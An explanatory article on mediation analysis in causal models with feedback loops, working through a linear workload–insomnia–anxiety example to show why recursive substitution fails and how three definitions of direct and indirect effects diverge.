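# Why mediated and path-specific effects become undefined or non-unique under feedback loops

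## Causal models, mediated effects and feedback

In causal inference, mediation analysis divides the effect of one variable on another among the causal paths between them. A drug may act on a disease directly, and also through a side effect that changes what else the patient takes. A variable in the middle of such a path is a mediator, and the part of the effect that passes through it is a mediated or indirect effect. A path-specific effect extends the idea to any chosen set of paths. Researchers developed the standard definitions for systems in which influence runs only one way, but many real systems contain feedback loops. For example, prices affect the quantities that people buy and sell, and those quantities affect prices. In a system with a loop, a mediated effect may be undefined, or it may have several values with no obvious reason to prefer one.

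### Structural equations and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving that variable from its direct causes and background noise. For a variable V, Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, uses the general form

V = f(direct causes of V, U).

The noise U covers everything that influences V but that the model does not represent separately. The full definition in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) adds a probability distribution for the noise. One draw from that distribution corresponds to one individual (a patient, a job applicant, a market on a given day). Solving the equations for that draw gives the individual's values, and repeating this over many draws gives a population.

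The model's causal graph has one node per variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The graph is acyclic if no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. One can then solve the equations by starting with the variables that have no causes in the model and working downstream, which gives every variable exactly one value.

The left-hand side of a structural equation is fixed as the variable that the mechanism determines, so the equals sign is not symmetric as it is in algebra. Kalinin (2026), in *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs*, contrasts this with the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which can be solved for either pressure or volume. The asymmetry matters when someone intervenes on the system. A node intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves all the other equations unchanged.

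Intervening differs from observing. People who have just taken aspirin have more headaches than other people, because headaches lead people to take aspirin. Making a random half of a group take aspirin cuts the link from headache to aspirin, and the comparison then shows what the drug does. The total effect of X on Y is the difference between two such interventions:

Total effect = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)],

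where Y(x) is the value that Y takes for an individual under do(X = x), and E is the average over the population.

### Direct and indirect effects

People often want to know the effect along a particular causal path rather than the total effect. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of sex discrimination in hiring. Sex may influence an applicant's qualifications, which influence hiring, but an employer in court answers only for the influence of sex on the decision itself. The total effect combines the two paths, and it can also mask them when their effects are opposed. In another of Pearl's examples, a birth-control pill may cause thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancies, which themselves raise the risk of thrombosis. The total effect therefore depends on how likely the women taking the pill would otherwise be to become pregnant.

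Let X be a treatment that goes from 0 (the baseline) to 1, let M be the mediator and Y the outcome, and let Y(x, m) be the value of Y under do(X = x) and do(M = m) together. The controlled direct effect at level m is

CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)].

The controlled direct effect is the effect on Y of changing the treatment X while setting the mediator M to the same value for everyone, so an experiment that randomizes both X and M can estimate it. It has no indirect counterpart, because holding variables fixed cannot block the direct path from X to Y.

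Pearl's natural effects get around this by giving each individual a mediator value of their own:

NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0)]

NIE = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0)]

Here M(0), the mediator's reference value, is its value for that individual when the treatment is at baseline. Y(1, M(0)) is a nested counterfactual, the outcome under treatment with the mediator at the value it would have had without treatment. In the hiring case, with men as the baseline, the natural direct effect is the change in men's hiring if employers treated their applications as though women had sent them. The natural indirect effect is the change if men had the qualifications they would have had as women, while employers still treated them as men.

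In Pearl's example of a drug and aspirin, the total, direct and indirect effects differ even for a single patient. The drug causes headaches, and patients with headaches take aspirin. A hypothetical patient takes aspirin if and only if treated, and the drug works for this patient only in the presence of aspirin. With treatment X, aspirin M and recovery Y each coded as 0 or 1, the patient's equations are M = X and Y = X × M. The total effect is 1, since the patient recovers if treated and not otherwise. The controlled direct effect is 1 with aspirin and 0 without. The natural direct effect is Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) = 0, because the patient takes no aspirin when untreated. The natural indirect effect is Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 0, because aspirin without the drug does nothing.

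The total effect of 1 therefore splits into a direct effect of 0 and an indirect effect of 0. Pearl's general identity is that the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change, from treatment back to baseline. For this patient the reverse indirect effect is Y(1, 0) − Y(1, 1) = −1, so the total effect is 0 − (−1) = 1. In *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, Steen and Vansteelandt (2018) instead measure the indirect effect with the treatment switched on, as E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, M(0))], so that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. This convention attributes this patient's entire recovery to the indirect effect. The two conventions differ only where treatment and mediator interact. In a linear model they give the same indirect effect, and the direct and indirect effects add up to the total.

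Natural effects depend on Y(1, M(0)), which nobody can observe for any individual because it combines the outcome under treatment with the value the mediator would take without treatment. Steen and Vansteelandt stress that estimating its average therefore requires assumptions that no experiment can check.

Separating routes is also useful outside the courtroom. Steen and Vansteelandt describe a trial of job-search workshops whose designers thought the workshops improved mental health partly by helping people find work again. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes training an AI agent only on the part of its actions' effect on reward that does not pass through "delicate" things such as users' political beliefs, so that it has no incentive to manipulate them.

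### Where loops come from

Reisach, Weichwald and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* that if causes precede their effects, a loop between two variables requires at least one of them to refer to more than one moment. Their example is again aspirin and headache. An aspirin at nine relieves a headache at ten, and a headache at three leads to another aspirin at four. Each cause precedes its effect, but a researcher who records only "aspirin taken today" and "headache today" has two variables that influence each other.

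*Discovering Cyclic Causal Models by Independent Components Analysis* (Lacerda et al., 2008) describes a construction by Fisher that produces cyclic equations by averaging over time. A long observation period contains n short reaction steps. At each step, the variables depend linearly on their values one step earlier, plus a noise term that stays constant through the period. When both sides are averaged over the period, the average on the left covers steps 1 to n and the average on the right covers steps 0 to n − 1. The two differ only in their end points, so the difference shrinks towards zero as n grows, provided the values stay bounded. In the limit, the averages depend on each other with the same coefficients as the step-by-step process. Averaging creates the loop in these equations, but the loop reflects real mutual influence between the variables across time steps.

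Loops also appear when a model covers only the state in which a process comes to rest. Bongers and colleagues work through a market in which demand D and supply S depend on the price P:

D = aP + noise, with a negative

S = bP + noise, with b positive

The price rises at a rate equal to demand minus supply, D − S. Buyers and sellers react to today's price, and the gap between demand and supply changes tomorrow's price, so nothing is circular over time. The price stops changing when D = S. This resting point is an equilibrium, meaning a set of values that satisfies every equation at once. A model of the equilibrium leaves out time, and in that model the price depends on the quantities while the quantities depend on the price. An equilibrium is stable if the underlying process returns to it after a small disturbance.

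Ni points out that this reading requires the noise to stay fixed while the system settles. If fresh noise arrives at every step, the system never comes to rest, and the long-run spread of its values generally differs from the one the equilibrium equations give.

Whether a loop is a real feature of the world or a by-product of leaving out time depends partly on the level of description. For physical systems in which influence takes time to spread, Kalinin treats a loop at a single instant as an artifact of suppressed time, but accepts models with loops at a coarser level. Saha, Rathore and Garain (2025), in *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions*, defend such models for studying equilibrium, or when measurements are further apart than the fastest feedback. Their examples include gene regulation and thyroid hormones. But coarse data can also make a strictly one-way influence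 look like a two-way loop, according to a 1976 result by Tiao and Wei on aggregation over time that *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) cites. Two-way dependence in monthly figures is therefore weak evidence of feedback without some knowledge of the underlying process.

### A running example: workload, insomnia and anxiety

A small linear model is enough to show most of the difficulties. Workload X raises both insomnia M and anxiety Y, and insomnia and anxiety feed each other:

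M = 0.2X + 0.5Y + U₁

Y = 0.4X + 0.8M + U₂

The numbers are invented. The loop between insomnia and anxiety is plausible but not settled. *Associations between Insomnia Symptoms and Anxiety Symptoms in Adults* describes the evidence for a two-way relationship between anxiety disorders and insomnia as strong and consistent. But Walker, Bridges and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Directional Effects of Insomnia, Anxiety, and Depression Symptoms*, followed 2,666 American adults through the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic and found that insomnia predicted later anxiety, with a small standardized coefficient of 0.060, while the coefficient from anxiety to later insomnia was 0.039 and not statistically significant. However, their two surveys were most of a year apart, so the study was poorly designed to detect a loop that may operate over days.

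To solve the model, put the equation for Y into the equation for M:

M = 0.2X + 0.5(0.4X + 0.8M + U₂) + U₁ = 0.4X + 0.4M + U₁ + 0.5U₂

M now appears on both sides. Subtracting 0.4M from each leaves 0.6M = 0.4X + U₁ + 0.5U₂, and dividing by 0.6 gives

M = 0.667X + (U₁ + 0.5U₂)/0.6.

Putting this back into the equation for Y gives

Y = 0.933X + (0.8U₁ + U₂)/0.6.

One more unit of workload thus raises insomnia by 0.667 and anxiety by 0.933, so the total effect of X on Y is 0.933.

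The loop gain is the product of the coefficients around the loop, here 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. An effect shrinks to 0.4 of its original size after one trip around the loop, 0.16 after two and 0.064 after three, and the sum 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + … converges to 1/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.667. Ni derives the same factor for a general two-variable loop. The factor is undefined when the loop gain is exactly 1, because the denominator is then zero.

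Letting the system settle gives the same figures. Everything starts at zero, workload rises by one unit, and the noise stays at zero. In each round, insomnia and anxiety are computed from their values in the round before.

| Round | Insomnia (M) | Anxiety (Y) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.560 |
| 3 | 0.480 | 0.720 |
| 4 | 0.560 | 0.784 |
| 10 | 0.660 | 0.924 |
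| Limit | 0.667 | 0.933 |

In round 1, only the direct effects of workload have acted. From round 2 on, insomnia and anxiety also increase each other, by a smaller amount each round. The process converges to the same values from any starting point, so the equilibrium is stable.

Unlike intervening on workload, intervening on a variable inside the loop breaks the loop. Suppose a treatment sets insomnia to a fixed level m. This removes the equation for M and leaves Y = 0.4X + 0.8m + U₂. One unit of insomnia then raises anxiety by 0.8, with no amplification, because anxiety no longer affects insomnia. Ni makes this point about loops in general and adds that ordinary regression will not recover such a coefficient. In the running example, if the two noise terms are independent and have equal variance, regressing anxiety on insomnia and workload gives a coefficient of 1.04 for insomnia instead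 of 0.8, because part of the association comes from anxious people sleeping badly.

If we delete the arrow from anxiety back to insomnia, so that M = 0.2X + U₁, Pearl's definitions apply. The natural direct effect of one unit of workload on anxiety is 0.4, the natural indirect effect through insomnia is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and they add up to the total effect of 0.56. Restoring the arrow raises the total to 0.933. Of the extra 0.373, 0.267 comes from influence that first reaches anxiety along workload's direct arrow and then goes round the loop through insomnia, so it could be called direct or mediated with about equal justification. The model is linear, which would rule out this ambiguity if there were no loop, but with the loop, reasonable definitions disagree about how much of the 0.933 goes through insomnia.

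## Why the standard definitions need a model without loops

To compute a quantity such as Y(1, M(0)), one first works out the mediator, then puts its value into the outcome equation. Researchers define mediated and path-specific effects using the general version of this procedure, called recursive substitution, which works only if the causal graph has no loops.

### Recursive substitution

In *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014) start from each variable's response to its direct causes alone, as given by the variable's structural equation. They then define the response of any variable V to a node intervention recursively. V responds to its direct causes, where each cause set by the intervention takes the set value, and every other cause takes the value it would have under the same intervention, found by applying the same rule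 to that cause.

For a treatment X, a mediator M and an outcome Y without a loop, the rule gives Y(x) = Y(x, M(x)). The intervention sets X to x, so x goes into the equation for Y. It does not set M, so M has to be computed from its own equation. The only direct cause of M is X, which is already set, so the calculation stops there. In the running example without the arrow from anxiety back to insomnia, the rule gives the total effect of 0.56 found earlier.

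A recursive definition needs a guarantee that it will stop. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen note that theirs stops because the graph has no directed cycles. Each application of the rule moves one arrow upstream, and in a finite acyclic graph there are eventually no arrows left to follow. In *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects*, Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson (2019) number the variables and allow each one to have direct causes only among those with lower numbers, which rules out cyclic causation.

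### Edge and path interventions

A node intervention on X changes the value that X passes to everything it influences. Mediation analysis requires changing X for some of the variables it influences while keeping it at baseline for others. An edge intervention makes this possible by setting the value that X passes along one arrow. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen define the response to an edge intervention with almost the same rule as before. For each cause of V, the rule uses the value assigned to the arrow from that cause to V if the intervention covers that arrow, and otherwise uses the cause's own response to the edge intervention. Assigning 1 to the arrow X → Y and 0 to the arrow X → M gives Y(1, M(0)), the nested counterfactual in Pearl's natural direct effect.

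They recommend discussing edge interventions only where one can at least conceive of delivering the component of a treatment that acts on one particular consequence. In their example, if smoking affects cardiovascular disease only through nicotine, then nicotine-free cigarettes simulate the absence of smoking only with respect to cardiovascular disease.

Edge interventions on the treatment cannot separate two paths that leave it along the same arrow. Suppose X influences M, and M influences Y both directly and through another variable N. The paths X → M → Y and X → M → N → Y both begin with X → M, but a path intervention can still assign 1 to the shorter path and 0 to the longer one. To find the response of Y, the rule again moves upstream from Y to its direct causes, but now also keeps a list of paths. On moving from Y to M, it removes the last arrow from every listed path that ends in M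 → Y, and drops any listed path that goes through M but leaves by a different arrow. It repeats this until a path has shrunk to a single arrow, then uses the value assigned to that path. The result here is Y(M(1), N(M(0))), where M takes its treated value when acting on Y directly and its baseline value when acting through N.

Two conditions in this definition matter for loops. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen define a path as a sequence in which each variable occurs exactly once. They also require that no path in the list be the beginning of another, because the two entries could assign conflicting values to the part they share. Without loops, paths that all run from X to Y meet this second condition automatically, since a path that continued beyond Y could never return to it. In the running example, X → Y → M → Y contains Y twice and begins with another path, X → Y. Listing both paths would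 violate both conditions, so the definition does not allow workload to be switched on for its direct influence on anxiety and off for the part of that influence that continues round the loop.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, instead follow Pearl in choosing the arrows along which influence may travel and blocking the others. Each equation then uses the reference value of any direct cause whose arrow is blocked, and the path-specific effect is the total effect of the treatment in this modified model.

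They assume an acyclic graph and rely on that assumption in one of their proofs. To simplify a problem, they move blocks upstream. If every arrow out of a variable is blocked, one can block the arrows into that variable instead. They prove that this process always ends, and remark that it could continue forever only in a cyclic or infinite graph. Applied mechanically to the running example, it continues forever. A block on M → Y becomes blocks on X → M and Y → M. Because Y → M is the only arrow out of anxiety (Y), the block on it becomes blocks on X → Y and M → Y, and the process repeats from M → Y.

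### Substitution in the running example

With the arrow from anxiety to insomnia restored, the direct causes of Y are X and M, and the direct causes of M are X and Y. Finding Y(x) requires M(x), and finding M(x) requires Y(x):

Y(x) = Y(x, M(x, Y(x, M(x, …))))

The nesting has no innermost term. With workload at 1 and the noise at zero, putting the equation for M into the equation for Y gives Y = 0.56 + 0.4Y. One can replace the Y on the right by the whole right-hand side, and then do so again:

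Y = 0.56 + 0.4Y

Y = 0.784 + 0.16Y

Y = 0.8736 + 0.064Y

Y = 0.90944 + 0.0256Y

All of these lines are true, but none of them gives the value of Y, because Y is still on the right. After n lines the equation is

Y = 0.56 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + … + 0.4ⁿ⁻¹) + 0.4ⁿY.

The leftover term 0.4ⁿY shrinks towards zero, so the rest approaches 0.933, the total effect found earlier by algebra. But taking the limit is an extra step that recursive substitution does not include. It also works here only because the loop gain happens to be 0.4, and the definition does not restrict the gain.

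### Paths and walks

The numbers that build up in the substitution are contributions from routes through the graph. In a linear model, each route contributes the product of the coefficients along it, and the total effect is the sum over all routes from cause to effect. The idea goes back to the geneticist Sewall Wright's work on path coefficients around 1920. Reiter, Gerhardus and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Inference on Process Graphs, Part I*, call it the path rule.

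The common claim that a loop creates infinitely many paths holds only if a path may repeat variables. Reiter and colleagues allow a path to repeat both variables and arrows, so under their convention a graph with a loop can have infinitely many paths. Under the convention of Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, a path visits no variable twice, so it has at most k − 1 arrows in a graph with k variables, and a finite graph has finitely many paths even if it contains loops. Routes that may repeat variables are better called walks, and a loop makes the number of walks infinite.

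In the running example, the two paths from workload to anxiety, X → Y and X → M → Y, together contribute 0.56 to the total effect. The remaining 0.373 comes from walks that are not paths because they repeat a variable. A definition that assigns effects only to paths must either leave this part out or include a rule for dividing it between the two paths.

The table lists the shortest walks from workload to anxiety.

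| Walk | Contribution | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X → Y | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| X → M → Y | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.56 |
| X → Y → M → Y | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.72 |
| X → M → Y → M → Y | 0.16 × 0.4 = 0.064 | 0.784 |
| X → Y → M → Y → M → Y | 0.16 × 0.4 = 0.064 | 0.848 |
| X → M → Y → M → Y → M → Y | 0.064 × 0.4 = 0.0256 | 0.874 |
| All walks | | 0.933 |

Each extra trip round the loop multiplies a walk's contribution by the loop gain, 0.4. The walks that start with X → Y therefore add up to 0.4/(1 − 0.4) = 0.667, and those that start with X → M add up to 0.16/(1 − 0.4) = 0.267, for a total of 0.933. The running totals match the anxiety levels in the earlier round-by-round table because influence crosses one arrow per round, so after n rounds the walks of up to n arrows have contributed.

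### The sum over walks as a matrix series

For larger systems it is easier to put the coefficients into a matrix B, in which the entry in row j and column k is the coefficient of variable k in the equation for variable j. For insomnia and anxiety, in that order, the rows of B are (0, 0.5) and (0.8, 0). Multiplying B by itself adds up the contributions of all walks with two arrows, and in general Bⁿ holds the contributions of all walks with n arrows. Here B² has 0.4 in both diagonal positions and zeros elsewhere, since two steps from either variable always lead back to it. The sum over walks of every length is

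I + B + B² + B³ + … = (I − B)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix, which stands for the walk with no arrows. The right-hand side has rows (1.667, 0.833) and (1.333, 1.667). Multiplying it by workload's direct effects, 0.2 and 0.4, gives the total effects of 0.667 on insomnia and 0.933 on anxiety.

*The Reticular Action Model* (Boker, 2018) describes how psychologists came to use this formula. For a chain of three variables, a short sum of powers of B is enough. If the last variable also influences the first, the sum becomes infinite, which at first seemed much harder to calculate. The psychologist John McArdle noted that when the series is multiplied by (I − B), every power of B appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving only I.

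This cancellation requires a condition that Boker doesn't state. If the sum stops at Bⁿ, multiplying it by (I − B) gives I − Bⁿ⁺¹, so the formula follows only if Bⁿ⁺¹ shrinks to zero as n grows. This happens exactly when all eigenvalues of B have magnitude below 1. (An eigenvalue is a number, possibly complex, by which a matrix scales some nonzero vector.) In a single loop of two variables, the eigenvalues are the two square roots of the loop gain, here about 0.632 and −0.632, so the loop gain must be between −1 and 1.

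When loops share a variable, checking each loop's gain separately is not enough to tell whether the series converges. *backShift* (2015), which introduces a method for learning cyclic graphs from data, notes that with intersecting loops every gain can be below 1 while an eigenvalue is larger than 1 in absolute value, and that the reverse can also happen. Suppose insomnia forms one loop with anxiety and another with irritability, each with a gain of 0.6. The nonzero eigenvalues are the square roots of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, or about ±1.095, so the series diverges although both gains are below 1. If the gains are 1.5 and −1 instead, the nonzero eigenvalues are the square roots of 0.5, so the series converges although the loop with gain 1.5 would diverge by itself.

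### A formula can give an answer when the series does not

The inverse (I − B)⁻¹ can exist even when the series does not converge. *Coarsening Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Cycles* (2026) states that the equations have exactly one solution whenever the determinant of I − B is not zero, and that requiring all eigenvalues of B to be below 1 in absolute value is a stronger condition that also makes the system dynamically stable. For a loop of two variables, the determinant is 1 minus the loop gain, so any gain other than 1 gives a unique solution.

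Changing one coefficient of the running example, the effect of anxiety on insomnia, shows what happens outside the range where the series converges.

| Effect of anxiety on insomnia | Loop gain | Series over walks | 1/(1 − gain) | Total effect of workload on anxiety from the equations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | converges | 1.667 | 0.933 |
| 1.25 | 1 | diverges | undefined | none |
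| 1.5 | 1.2 | diverges | −5 | −2.8 |
| −1.5 | −1.2 | diverges | 0.455 | 0.255 |

With a gain of 1, the substitution gives Y = 0.56X + Y plus noise. The Y cancels, so no value of Y satisfies the equation unless 0.56X plus the noise happens to equal zero.

The gain of 1.2 is more deceptive because the formula still gives a finite answer. The series 1 + 1.2 + 1.44 + … grows without limit, but the formula gives 1/(1 − 1.2) = −5. Multiplied by 0.56, this gives a total effect of −2.8, so an extra unit of workload lowers anxiety by 2.8 in a model where every coefficient is positive. This does solve the equations, since both hold when workload is 1, insomnia is −4 and anxiety is −2.8. But if the system starts at zero and workload rises by one unit, anxiety goes to 0.4, 0.56, 1.04, 1.232 and 1.808 in the first five rounds and then keeps rising. The equilibrium at −2.8 is unstable, and a system that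 moves round by round never reaches it.

So −2.8 is the difference between the equilibria with and without the extra workload, and it is a poor guide to what would happen if someone's workload went up. It is also not a sum of effects along routes. Substituting twice gives Y = 1.232 + 1.44Y, which holds at Y = −2.8 only because the leftover term, 1.44Y, is −4.032 and outweighs the 1.232 from the walks. Further substitution makes both terms larger in magnitude. It doesn't make sense to call the first term "the effect so far" at any stage.

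With a gain of −1.2, the series diverges but the equations still give a sensible answer. Here anxiety reduces insomnia, perhaps because worried people wear themselves out. The series 1 − 1.2 + 1.44 − … swings more and more widely, and so does a system that updates in rounds, since each correction overshoots by more than the last. But if insomnia and anxiety adjust gradually, the system settles at 0.255. Ni derives the condition for settling this way, which is that the real parts of the eigenvalues must be below 1. This is weaker than requiring their sizes to be below 1. With a gain of −1.2, the eigenvalues are imaginary numbers of size 1.095, so their real parts are zero and the condition holds. With a gain of 1.2, one eigenvalue is the real number 1.095, so the system doesn't settle under gradual adjustment either.

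Ni's condition applies when all variables adjust at the same rate. In larger systems, whether the system settles may also depend on how fast each variable adjusts, although these rates don't change the equilibrium itself. The structural equations describe only the equilibrium, not how the variables adjust. The series I + B + B² + … is therefore a doubtful basis for a general definition of an effect, since it does not converge for some systems that settle at a stable equilibrium.

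### Systems that stop after a few cycles

Everything so far, like the usual estimates of effects in models with loops, assumes that influence can go round a loop forever. Hayduk (2009), in *Finite Feedback Cycling in Structural Equation Models*, objects that the real world might allow only a few cycles. Hayduk uses a hypothetical model to show that many coefficients estimated under the usual assumption are substantially biased if the cycling stops early.

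In the running example, suppose influence can make at most one full trip round the loop. The total effect of workload on anxiety is then the sum of the first four walks in the table, 0.784, and its total effect on insomnia is 0.56. Suppose also that an analyst knows these totals and workload's direct effects, 0.4 on anxiety and 0.2 on insomnia, and uses the ordinary equations to calculate the two effects in the loop. The equation for insomnia gives (0.56 − 0.2)/0.784 = 0.459 for the effect of anxiety on insomnia, but the true value is 0.5. The equation for anxiety gives (0.784 − 0.4)/0.56 = 0.686 for the effect of insomnia on anxiety, but the true value is 0.8. The analyst underestimates both effects even though the graph and the arithmetic are correct.

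According to Hayduk, how much researchers can recover depends on whether the world permits partial cycles as well as full ones. If it does, some of the usual estimates are correct, and researchers can work out the rest by hand from the total effects. If it does not, recovery may be impossible. Hayduk proposes that software add up only a chosen number of powers of B, such as the first four, instead of using the full inverse. Common programs did not offer this in 2009. Hayduk also insists that researchers choose the number of cycles from their theory of the subject rather than leave the choice to a statistician.

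Finite cycling would remove the problem of convergence. A finite sum always has a value, even with a loop gain of 1.2, where one permitted cycle gives a total effect of 0.56 × 2.2 = 1.232. But the structural equations would no longer all hold at once. After one cycle in the original example, insomnia is 0.56 and anxiety is 0.784, but the equation for insomnia gives 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.784 = 0.592. If anxiety is still disturbing people's sleep, insomnia should go on rising, so a theory with finite cycling has to explain why it stops. Sometimes there is a good reason, such as a fixed number of offers in a negotiation or a survey taken before the system has settled. Without one, an equilibrium is the more natural assumption.

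### Undefined effects and effects that no data can reveal

Path-specific effects can be problematic even without loops, and this older problem is easy to confuse with the one loops cause. Avin and colleagues illustrate it with AZT, a drug for AIDS patients that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Doctors give antibiotics for the pneumonia, and patients take painkillers for the headaches. The drug, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly.

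Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if antibiotics acted on survival as they would have without AZT. This means blocking the arrow from antibiotics to survival and leaving all the others open. Pneumonia must then take the value it has with AZT where it affects survival directly, and the value it has without AZT where it affects survival through antibiotics. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness because its value differs between paths, like the story of a witness who recants. In general, a recanting witness is a variable that the treatment influences along an open path and that influences the outcome along both an open path and a blocked one.

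The effect therefore depends on how often the same patient would have pneumonia both with and without AZT. No experiment shows this, because nobody can observe one patient under both conditions. Avin and colleagues prove the point by building two models that give the same results in every possible experiment. In terms of the AZT example, each model has three equally common types of patient:

| Type of patient | First model | Second model |
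| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | pneumonia only without AZT | never pneumonia |
| 2 | pneumonia only with AZT | pneumonia only with AZT |
| 3 | pneumonia only with AZT | always pneumonia |

In both models, a third of patients have pneumonia without AZT and two thirds have it with AZT, so no trial, however large, could distinguish the models. But in the first model no patient would have pneumonia both with and without AZT, and in the second a third of them would. When the outcome depends on both paths from pneumonia, Avin and colleagues calculate that the probability of a good outcome in the path-specific scenario is 1 in the first model and 5/6 in the second.

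The effect has an exact value in each of these models, but we cannot tell from data which model is true. The effect is therefore defined but not identifiable. If there is no recanting witness and the noise terms of different variables are independent, experiments are enough to calculate a path-specific effect. For example, blocking the arrow from painkillers to survival causes no problem, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

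Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen extend this by ranking interventions by the strength of the assumptions needed to estimate their effects. With data on every variable in the graph, one can estimate the response to a node intervention under assumptions that one could in principle check with an ideal randomized trial. Edge interventions that send different values of one variable along different arrows need stronger assumptions, which cannot be checked with any trial. Even these are not enough to estimate the response to a path intervention that cannot be rewritten as an edge intervention. All of these responses are still well defined, because the graph is acyclic and so the substitution ends.

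A loop causes a different kind of problem, which our linear example shows clearly. Avin and colleagues point out that one can identify path-specific effects in linear models even when there is a recanting witness. In the running example we know every coefficient exactly, so there is nothing left to estimate. Yet recursive substitution still produces no value for Y, and we still do not know how much of the 0.933 to count as passing through insomnia.

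### Solving the equations together

Counterfactuals can also be defined without working upstream. Malinsky and colleagues mention an equivalent description of recursive substitution, in which one replaces the equation of each intervened variable with a constant and takes the values that the modified equations give. In an acyclic model, both descriptions give the same values. In a model with a loop, one can still look for values that satisfy all the modified equations at once. The algebra that first gave 0.667 and 0.933 for the running example did this, without infinite nesting or a sum over walks.

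The same idea extends to edge interventions. An edge intervention on the arrow from X to Y replaces X with the assigned value in the equation for Y and leaves X as it is in the other equations. The path-specific effects of Avin and colleagues already have this form, because they are total effects in a model with modified equations. To compute them, one solves the original equations with the treatment at baseline to find the reference values, puts these into the modified equations wherever an arrow is blocked, and solves again.

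This only works if there is exactly one solution. Avin and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of a causal model, in which the equations together must determine every variable from the noise. Acyclic models always meet it, even after an intervention, because fixing a variable or the value on an arrow cannot create a loop. Cyclic models are not guaranteed to meet it. Ni warns that anyone who uses one for interventions has to check again that each modified system has exactly one solution.

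In an acyclic model, an arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y, so changing X changes Y while an experimenter holds all other variables fixed. Bongers and colleagues show that this test can fail in a cyclic model, because the equation for Y may not determine Y uniquely even when everything else is fixed. According to *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem* (2025), existing approaches to cyclic models treat the probabilities as well defined only when the solution is unique. The paper tries to relax this restriction for variables with finitely many values. A mediated effect usually involves more than one system of equations. For Y(1, M(0)), one system supplies the mediator's reference value and another supplies the outcome, and both need exactly one solution.

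## Three definitions of a mediated effect that part ways in a loop

In the running example, each system of equations needed to compute a mediated effect has exactly one solution, so every effect is defined. But there is more than one way to extend Pearl's definitions to a model with a loop. The three versions below all give a direct effect of 0.4 and an indirect effect of 0.16 if anxiety does not affect insomnia. If it does, they give different numbers, each correct under its own definition.

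### The three calculations

Each calculation compares a workload of 1 with a workload of 0. The model is linear and each individual keeps the same noise throughout, so the noise cancels and we can set it to zero. Insomnia and anxiety are then both zero when workload is 0. The equations are M = 0.2X + 0.5Y and Y = 0.4X + 0.8M, where X is workload, M is insomnia and Y is anxiety. Solving them gives total effects of workload of 0.667 on insomnia and 0.933 on anxiety.

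The mediator-held definition applies Pearl's formulas literally. For the direct effect, holding insomnia (M) at its reference value of 0 removes the equation for M and leaves anxiety (Y) at 0.4. For the indirect effect, workload stays at 0 and insomnia takes the value it reaches under the higher workload, 0.667, so anxiety is 0.8 × 0.667 = 0.533. The two effects add up to 0.933.

The treatment-edge definition uses an edge intervention on the treatment. Workload changes along only one of its outgoing arrows, and then the whole loop settles again, with nobody holding insomnia at any value. For the direct effect, workload is 1 in the equation for Y and 0 in the equation for M:

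M = 0.5Y

Y = 0.4 + 0.8M

Substituting gives Y = 0.4 + 0.4Y, so anxiety is 0.4/0.6 = 0.667. For the indirect effect, we set workload to 1 only in the equation for M, which gives M = 0.2 + 0.5Y and Y = 0.8M. Then Y = 0.16 + 0.4Y, so anxiety is 0.16/0.6 = 0.267. The two effects also add up to 0.933.

Under the single-path definition, only the arrows on one path respond, and every other arrow carries its reference value. For the path X → Y, insomnia enters the anxiety equation at its reference value of 0, so anxiety is 0.4. For the path X → M → Y, the insomnia equation uses 1 for workload and 0 for anxiety, so insomnia is 0.2 and anxiety is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The two effects add up to 0.56, and neither path accounts for the remaining 0.373 of the total effect.

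| Definition | Direct | Indirect | Neither | Direct share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mediator-held | 0.400 | 0.533 | 0 | 43% |
| Treatment-edge | 0.667 | 0.267 | 0 | 71% |
| Single-path | 0.400 | 0.160 | 0.373 | 43% |

An analyst would report that most of the effect of workload on anxiety goes through insomnia under the mediator-held definition, but less than half under the treatment-edge definition.

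The gap between the treatment-edge and mediator-held definitions widens as the loop gets stronger. The treatment-edge direct share is 0.4/0.56 = 71% at any loop gain, because the loop amplifies the direct and total effects by the same factor. The mediator-held direct effect stays at 0.4 while the total grows, so its share falls. If the effect of anxiety on insomnia were 1 instead of 0.5, the loop gain would be 0.8 and the total effect 2.8. The direct share would then be 14% on the mediator-held definition and still 71% on the treatment-edge definition.

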